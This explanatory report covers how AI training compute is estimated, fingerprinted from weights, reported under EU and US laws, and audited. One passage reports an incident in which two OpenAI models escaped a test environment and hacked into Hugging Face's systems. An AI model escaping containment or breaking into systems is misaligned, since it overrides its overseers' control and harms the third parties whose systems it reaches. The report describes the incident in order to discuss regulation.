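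Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the newer methods could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. At $2 per H100-hour and the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, the two totals would buy about 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An estimate of 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 falls between them, which fits a model that was better than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute. These bounds are rough, because Epoch AI also notes that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train and that GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less, so $200 million may be too low.

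The claim that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 is more certain than the estimate for either model, because both estimates share many uncertain assumptions. Epoch AI also gives practical reasons why OpenAI would have used less compute. Competition left the company little time, and post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more high-quality data than it had ready.

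OpenAI's overall spending, however, was rising. Epoch AI, using projections reported by The Information, estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Someone who assumed that the final training run grew with the budget would have concluded that GPT-5 was the larger run.

Epoch AI also pointed out that if OpenAI used a larger model to generate training data for GPT-5, it isn't clear whether GPT-5's total should include the compute used to train that larger model. Epoch AI's database adds in the compute of any pretrained model that a developer builds on, but lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column.

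### Chip fingerprints in published weights

If a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can sometimes identify the chips even if the developer doesn't disclose them. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, published evidence that six recent Chinese models carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The US requires a license to export these chips to China, and none has been reported. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* uses only the numbers in the published weights.

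The traces arise just before training, when software fills the model with pseudorandom starting values. These values depend on both the chip and a seed, a number that lets engineers repeat the same sequence. A GPU divides the job among many parallel threads, and each thread writes its own sequence of numbers at regular intervals through the model. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, explains that a large job uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processor cores, so chips with different numbers of cores leave different patterns.

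| Nvidia chips | Processor cores | Threads | Models with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Ling-3.0-flash |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| GB200, GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

In a simplified example, an H800 and a B200 given the same seed would put different numbers at position 300,000, counting from zero. On the H800, every thread has already supplied one number by then, so the value is the second number from thread 29,664. The B200 has more threads, so the value is the first number from thread 300,000.

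Training changes most of these values, but by different amounts. Parameters for tokens that never appeared in the training data stay almost exactly at their starting values. Many others keep a faint statistical relationship to their starting values, and this relationship becomes detectable across a very large number of parameters. Unemployment Labs searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced the surviving pattern, then tested that combination on weights it had left out of the search. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, it also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips.

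A search through about 6 trillion combinations will find some good matches by luck. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best of these would be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. Its strongest results for the six models are 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The method also gave the right chip type for all 24 models whose developers had publicly named their hardware. That is a good record, but the sample is modest. A method that was wrong 10% of the time would still get all 24 right about 8% of the time. The fingerprint shows which chips created a model's starting values, and a developer could in principle create those on one machine and train on another. The 24 matches suggest that developers usually use the same chip type for both.

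At least one model, Kimi K2.7-Code, is a mixed case. Moonshot AI posted it six weeks before K3, and its weights come from the older Hopper generation of chips, except for a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be a later version of the same model, so the six models could come from only five pretraining runs.

Unemployment Labs found one alternative to Blackwell, AMD's MI300X, which produces the same layouts when it runs with 148 or 152 active cores. Nvidia and AMD chips perform one calculation slightly differently, so the researchers checked 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash where the results should disagree. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test didn't settle which chip was used for the other five models. For those, the argument against AMD is that a developer would have had to configure a whole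 cluster in an unusual way, and that US controls also restrict exports of the MI300X to China.

### What the fingerprint can't show

The fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were or who owned them. *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026) describes Chinese companies renting Nvidia GPUs in third countries, often in Southeast Asia. In it, the investor Stephen Wu argues that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", so a customer in Shenzhen could legally log in to a data center in Malaysia.

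Smuggled chips would produce the same evidence. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that were dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said this "seems far-fetched". White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in 2026 that Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Unemployment Labs' results support the claim that both companies used such chips, but they don't show how the companies got them or whether anyone broke the law.

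The method also can't settle the older argument about whether DeepSeek had H100s. The H800 has the same number of cores as the H100, so the method would give the same result for DeepSeek-V3 on either chip.

The fingerprint contributes only the chip type, and therefore the chip's peak speed, to an estimate of training compute. It works only on open-weight models, whose parameters outsiders can already count, so it can't be used on GPT-5 or Claude. Unemployment Labs estimates the size of each cluster, but it works backward from training compute, which it calculates with the usual formula and then divides by an assumed speed and duration.

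The results are rough. Unemployment Labs' best estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs, within a range of 750 to 6,000. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the range is 250 to 4,500, a factor of 18. According to Owen, the report explicitly describes these estimates as low-confidence.

As a check, Unemployment Labs applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, compared with the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This close match depends on the assumed utilization and training time. Unemployment Labs' report assumes 35% utilization, which happens to be V3's actual MFU when calculated from parameters and tokens. With the report's usual assumption of two to three months, V3 would need only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips. A run of six to eight weeks gives about 2,000 to 2,600, and DeepSeek had disclosed figures that imply 54 days. The check confirms that the formula works with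 good inputs, but not how close the estimates are for models whose training time and utilization outsiders don't know.

### Forecasts for Claude

Anthropic's figures are a harder test of outside estimates because the forecasts came before them. Around the end of 2024, one forecast predicted that Anthropic's models of mid to late 2025 would be trained with 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. It was based on a new Amazon cluster of about 400,000 Trainium 2 chips, each with a BF16 peak of 650 trillion FLOP/s. Running all of them for two to four months at 40% utilization gives 5.4 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

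McCandlish's limit for most of the Claude models released in 2026 is 10^26 FLOP, so the forecast for the previous year was at least five to ten times higher. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the limit includes post-training and reinforcement learning. Leaving out those stages therefore can't explain the gap.

The comparison still doesn't prove the forecast wrong. McCandlish was talking about most models released in 2026, not 2025. Anthropic could have trained one very large model in 2025 and smaller ones afterward, much as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But if the forecast was meant to describe a typical new Claude model, it was probably far too high.

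The likely mistake was to assume that one model would get the whole cluster for months. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour and Llama 3's training speed per GPU, $10 billion would buy about 7 × 10^27 FLOP, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 1.4% of that. The spending total doesn't show whether the rest included a much larger run.

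Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, revised one of his own in reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His new guess follows from a smaller model and fewer tokens per parameter:

| | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guess | 650 billion | 120 | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
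| Revised guess | 450 billion | 60 | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The compute column uses the usual formula. Because the token count is a multiple of the parameter count, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 44% error in the parameter count alone doubles the total, and the change in the token ratio doubles it again.

Nesov's case also shows that a model's price isn't enough to determine its size. A smaller model should be cheaper to run, so his original calculation would now imply a higher profit margin than he thinks Anthropic earns. To keep the margin the same, he lowered his assumption about how much of their capability Anthropic's chips use when running the model, from 60–70% to perhaps 40%. Both versions fit the price, but their training compute differs by a factor of four.

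He reads the statement as allowing for larger models. He thinks the Fable and Mythos models probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 perhaps did too. He uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5. Anthropic has not confirmed any of this.

The Claude estimates were too high, and Epoch AI's estimate of R1's training cost was too high by a factor of more than three. These few cases aren't a fair sample of outside estimates, because developers choose which figures to release. A company that considers itself efficient has more reason to correct an estimate that is too high than one that is too low.

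### When a reported utilization is wrong

Outsiders generally treat a developer's reported MFU as better than a guess, but developers can get it wrong too. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study of Nvidia's internal computing, compares the MFU reported by training software with measurements from the chips themselves. The chip records how often its matrix circuits are busy and how fast its clock is running. Multiplying the two, each as a share of its maximum, gives a utilization figure that requires no knowledge of the model.

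One job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54%, among the highest in the fleet, but the chips' counters showed 26%. The job was training a mixture-of-experts model that compressed its data to a quarter of the width before sending it to the experts. The software calculated the experts' work as if the data were still full width, which inflated the operation count about threefold. The corrected MFU was 18%. The counter reading was higher partly because the counters also include padding and recomputation.

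The same software miscounted a second group of models, which combined several types of layer. It treated every layer as the same standard type and reported an MFU of 25%, when the counters showed 16%. The two errors together affected 82 of the 608 training jobs in the comparison. Reported MFU can also be too low. For a video and image model, it was 26% while the counters measured 34%, a bigger gap than padding would normally cause.

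These were internal figures from one research group, and Nvidia didn't publish them as facts about a released model. Average errors were also smaller for larger jobs, below five percentage points on runs of at least 768 GPUs. Still, frontier model developers increasingly use the kinds of designs that caused the mistakes, and a technical report normally gives the percentage without the calculation behind it.

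The jobs also ran less efficiently than outsiders tend to assume. Their MFU averaged 25%, and the nine largest, on 5,888 H100s each, averaged under 14%. Many of the jobs were probably experiments that nobody had tuned carefully, so a flagship run should do better. But outsiders estimating a company's total research compute from its chips may be safer starting from 25% than from 40%.

If a developer had published the 54% figure, anyone using it in the hardware formula would have overstated the training compute by a factor of 2.9. Readers could have caught the error by estimating compute from parameters and tokens, which don't depend on the software's operation count. But if the developer had also taken its total training compute from the same software, the chip count, duration, MFU and total would all have been consistent, and a reader without the parameter and token counts could not have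 told that the MFU and total were wrong.

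## What laws let governments and the public see

A reader without parameter and token counts can't catch a utilization error like the one at Nvidia. A regulator with those numbers could, and the EU AI Act lets regulators ask for them. State laws in the US use training compute to decide which models they cover, but don't require developers to report it to anyone. Neither the EU nor any of these states requires developers to publish their training compute.

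| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Compute threshold | Compute details for the government | Compute details for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; clusters of 10^20 FLOP/s | Training plans; location and total speed of large clusters | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Notice of crossing the threshold; compute, training time and energy on request | None |
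| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 FLOP | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Bill in Congress, since revised | 10^26 FLOP | None | None |

### Executive Order 14110

An executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Both kinds of report went to the government in confidence.

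The order defined a large cluster as machines in one data center, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that maximum takes about 101,000 H100s at their BF16 peak, or half as many at their FP8 peak. The best-documented cluster and model of 2024 were both below the order's thresholds. Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s would have reached a quarter of the cluster threshold in BF16, and Llama 3.1 405B took 38% of the compute that made a model reportable.

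In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump took office. He revoked the order on his first day (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (ETO AGORA database), used the same two thresholds, but Congress did not pass it. The later state laws adopted the order's threshold for models but not its requirement to report clusters.

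### The EU AI Act

The EU law imposes two separate duties, one of which is notification. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate total training compute before a large pretraining run begins, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. The law presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties, although the developer can argue that its model is an exception.

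Developers must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the model's architecture, number of parameters, amount of training data, compute, training time and known or estimated energy use. Developers are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source license and it falls below the systemic-risk threshold.

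The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, turns the list into a form with fields for compute in FLOP, training time in both calendar days and hardware days (such as a number of H100-days), energy in megawatt-hours, and the methods behind the estimates. A regulator can work out utilization from the compute and hardware days, as readers can for DeepSeek-V3. A result near V3's 35% would be believable, but 80% would be a reason to question the reported figures.

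The AI Office can also check the total training compute against the number of parameters and the amount of training data. For a mixture-of-experts model, this check requires the number of active parameters, but the form asks for the total number. The AI Office would have to find the active count in the description of the architecture or request it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Both companies must still comply with Annex XI, but they can document their models in another way.

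The documentation duty began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission may not yet have documentation for many of the models in earlier disputes over compute, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

EU law protects the contents of these documents as confidential. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of them but doesn't require it. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Being on the list suggests that a model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but doesn't prove it, because the Commission can also designate models below that threshold for their capabilities.

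### California, New York and Illinois

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists three states with laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. The laws in all three focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing one, the developer must publish a transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

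Neither the transparency report nor the confidential summaries have to include training compute, so California has no routine way of learning which models exceed its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and the state would have to investigate to find out that a developer had miscounted.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, largely resembles California's law after amendments. It sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the act requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two laws because all three require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports.

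DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the language of a draft federal bill from June could override all three states' rules for frontier developers.

### The bills in Congress

Three other federal proposals, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would leave stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe the three as similar in outline. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

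The first version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists 11 items for a developer's public transparency report, from the release date to the results of risk assessments, but training compute is not one of them. Large developers would also have to register with the government, but the registration covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred this version to committee in July. Rep. Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised bill in November.

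The July text would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety practices. The assessors could demand any records reasonably necessary for that work, including compute logs if they needed them to judge a risk, but the bill doesn't require them to verify a model's training compute.

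The bill also forbids knowingly false statements in a transparency report, but only on subjects the report must cover. If a developer volunteered a false compute figure, this clause would not apply, although other laws against deception might.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises "increased transparency from frontier labs" but doesn't mention compute reports.

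The SAFE draft could still lead to them. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for evaluating AI, require companies to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, and CAISI couldn't enforce a limit on it without figures it trusted. But most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

### Confidential and public reporting

A government needs a model's compute figure to apply a threshold, but the figure doesn't have to be public. Confidential reporting also answers much of developers' objection that disclosure helps competitors, because rivals don't see the figure. However, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator checked the figure or treated companies alike.

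Publication lets more people check a company's figures. Readers could use Meta's published interruption counts to find that its percentage for faulty GPUs was wrong, and they can see that Writer's GPU-hours don't match its published chip count and duration. When a file is confidential, the regulator has to rely on its own staff to catch such mistakes.

To enforce export controls, officials looking for smuggled chips need to know the chips' type, location and owner. Total training compute reveals none of these. The fingerprint study of Chinese models identified Blackwell chips from published weights but couldn't locate them. Executive Order 14110's cluster reports would have included locations, but only for very large clusters, and the US could not easily have applied the requirement to a foreign company's data center abroad.

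Sellers' records aren't always enough either. According to Hashim and colleagues, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had not known that a customer, Megaspeed, was diverting the company's chips to China. Confidential reports from cluster owners would let officials check the seller's count. Publishing the clusters' exact locations would add little and could create security risks.

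The EU's confidential documentation could let officials add up energy consumption across models. However, Annex XI allows developers who don't know a model's energy use to estimate it from the computing resources used. Such an estimate, like BLOOM's 433 MWh, is calculated from GPU-hours, so it can't confirm them. Regulators also can't use it to determine the effect on a particular power grid unless they know where the training took place.

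Independent researchers studying how fast training compute grows, or how well it predicts capability, can't use figures disclosed only to regulators. In the 2025 Transparency Index, only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final runs, and neither trains models near the frontier. Researchers therefore have to rely largely on estimates to chart trends for leading models, even where a regulator may have the actual numbers.

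### Why thresholds need trustworthy figures

Under a compute threshold, a developer's own calculation determines whether it has a legal duty, and the choice of method can change the result. For Beam's pretraining, the hardware formula, before subtracting lost time, gives a total about 40% higher than the one calculated from parameter and token counts. In a run three times as large, the same gap would put the parameter and token total at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware total at 1.4 × 10^25, on opposite sides of the EU's threshold.

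The laws also differ in which compute they count. The EU includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic data. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER text mention the original training run and later modifications, but not data generation. A developer could therefore truthfully report two different totals for the same model, so a reported figure is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

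Errors aren't always accidental, because a company just below a threshold saves itself work by staying there and can choose which stages to count when the rules are vague. An honest company may also trust faulty software, as Nvidia's researchers did. A regulator therefore needs the inputs to the calculation as well as the total. Annex XI requires most of these inputs, while the state laws require none.

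Some lawmakers would set the threshold in dollars instead of FLOP. The AI Kill Switch Act would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That amount would buy 4.8 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume and the speed Meta reported for Llama 3. As chips improve, the same money buys more compute, so the threshold's equivalent in FLOP would rise automatically.

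Spending is no easier to verify, as the dispute over DeepSeek-V3's cost showed. If "developed" includes experiments before the final run, a $100 million threshold would cover models whose final runs cost far less.

### Does compute still identify the strongest models?

Accurate figures would be of limited use if training compute no longer indicated which models were dangerous, as Epoch AI argues in an essay written with contributors to Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter. When the EU drafted its law, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now get large gains in other ways.

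The essay compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and thinks that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have achieved almost nothing. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering, which doesn't count as training.

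DeepSeek's R1-Zero is an even stronger example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which by DeepSeek's published figures took less than 4% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining. A threshold based on total FLOP would barely distinguish R1-Zero from V3.

Distillation creates another gap, because it can transfer much of what a large model learned to a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A regulator that counts only the smaller model's training run misses most of the computation behind the result. Adding the teacher's full compute to every student's total would count the same run many times. Connecting models to tools such as web search also makes them more capable without further training.

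Caputo raised a related concern in January 2025. The EU can designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, but he expected officials to rely heavily on the 10^25 threshold because they can't evaluate every general-purpose model. If he is right, models below the threshold will get less attention than the law allows. Reports at the time suggested that pretraining was reaching its limits. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show pretraining still improving, and faster than before, but his legal point doesn't depend on a slowdown.

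Epoch AI suggests that governments keep using compute thresholds to choose which models deserve scrutiny, then use evaluations to judge them. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterward, and the unit is the same for every company. Capability tests have none of these advantages before a model exists. This division of labor is sound, but it works only if the threshold is low enough to cover the models that need scrutiny.

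A low threshold can leave regulators with many models to review. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 in its less aggressive scenario and 528 in its more aggressive one. These totals count all models built on the same pretraining run as one, so a regulator that counted each version separately would have more to review. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise their thresholds over time.

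### Anthropic's proposal of 10^25 FLOP

Anthropic wants to lower the compute threshold. When it supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models since June 2026. Sam McCandlish repeated the proposal in December and said that most of the year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

On those numbers, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not count as frontier models under SB 53, so the law would not require transparency reports for them. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. He also wants regulators to consider a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, instead of relying on the size of a single training run.

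His example of the problem was a July 2026 incident in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems. McCandlish said relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident outside regulation. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published the models' training compute.

McCandlish says the proposal would probably affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden rivals. Limiting the lower threshold to large developers would also exempt small companies and universities from it, which partly addresses the concern about how many developers would be covered.

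A training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations would miss some important models. DeepSeek-V3 used a third of that amount, and R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, needed little additional compute. A test based on company size would not necessarily catch such models either, since a company with modest revenue can produce a capable model.

Replies on LessWrong to Anthropic's figures mostly concerned international monitoring of computing clusters, a bigger problem than where to set a domestic threshold. backslashN thought the figures were very bad news for agreements that depend on such monitoring. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers share better algorithms publicly, on the assumption that governments would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter inferred that secret projects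 would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause could not last as long.

At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Such a cluster has about a tenth of the BF16 speed at which Executive Order 14110 required a report. A government that adopted Anthropic's threshold for models would need to monitor much smaller clusters than the order covered to enforce it.

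Vladimir Nesov was less pessimistic, replying that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If newer methods make training about three times as efficient, his guess for Claude Fable 5 implies that matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching a stronger model would take more. On this argument, thresholds still have some use, but they become less useful as training gets more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^25 about two years later.

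The European Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold as technology develops. California's technology department must make yearly recommendations on the state law's definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, but can't change the definitions itself. The July FRONTIER text would let the regulator raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though the regulator would have to consider improvements in algorithms. Under that version, Congress would have to pass a new law to adopt Anthropic's proposal.

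### Dean and Larsen's audited compute logs

Governments could instead monitor how a whole company uses its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026) describes a plan for doing this to verify a slowdown in which companies shift compute from making AI more capable to uses such as serving customers.

Each company would log every workload in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type, time and user. The entry for a research job would also include its code, its datasets and links to any jobs or AI agents it started. For a model answering requests, the log would record the number of tokens, whether the output was later used for training, and the transcript, unless the company had agreed to keep none of the customer's data.

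The company would convert the GPU-hours of different chips into one unit, then use AI and human reviewers to classify the work. "Capabilities" work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. The company would also estimate how much compute sat idle. In one example, the result is:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development on capabilities | 64% |
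| Serving customers, with no use in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the output used in training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count the 2% as capabilities work too, for a total of 66%. In their example of a slowdown, that total falls to 20%, and serving customers rises to 51%.

The company would publish its split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were misclassified, the sample would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. Readers could spot the misclassification only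 if the descriptions were honest and detailed enough.

An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant pressure.

A measurement with an error of that size could still show whether a company had cut capabilities work from 66% of its compute to 20%, but it could not rule out a hidden training run. If the 6% is a share of all compute, it would equal 60,000 GPUs at a company with a million H100s. At 40% MFU, those GPUs could perform 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, nearly three times the EU's threshold.

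The system also requires trust in executives, who could lie, and in staff, who could conspire without the executives' knowledge. A company could also rent computers elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or stretch the definition of work that doesn't improve capabilities. Dean and Larsen warn that either can happen without anyone intending to deceive, and want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

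They would start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires, then move them to financial filings or a regulation with penalties strong enough to deter violations. They expect legal exposure to make chief executives and boards check their companies' numbers more carefully. The published percentages would not reveal the compute behind any one model, but an auditor with access to the logs could add up the compute used by that model's training jobs and compare the total with the developer's figure.
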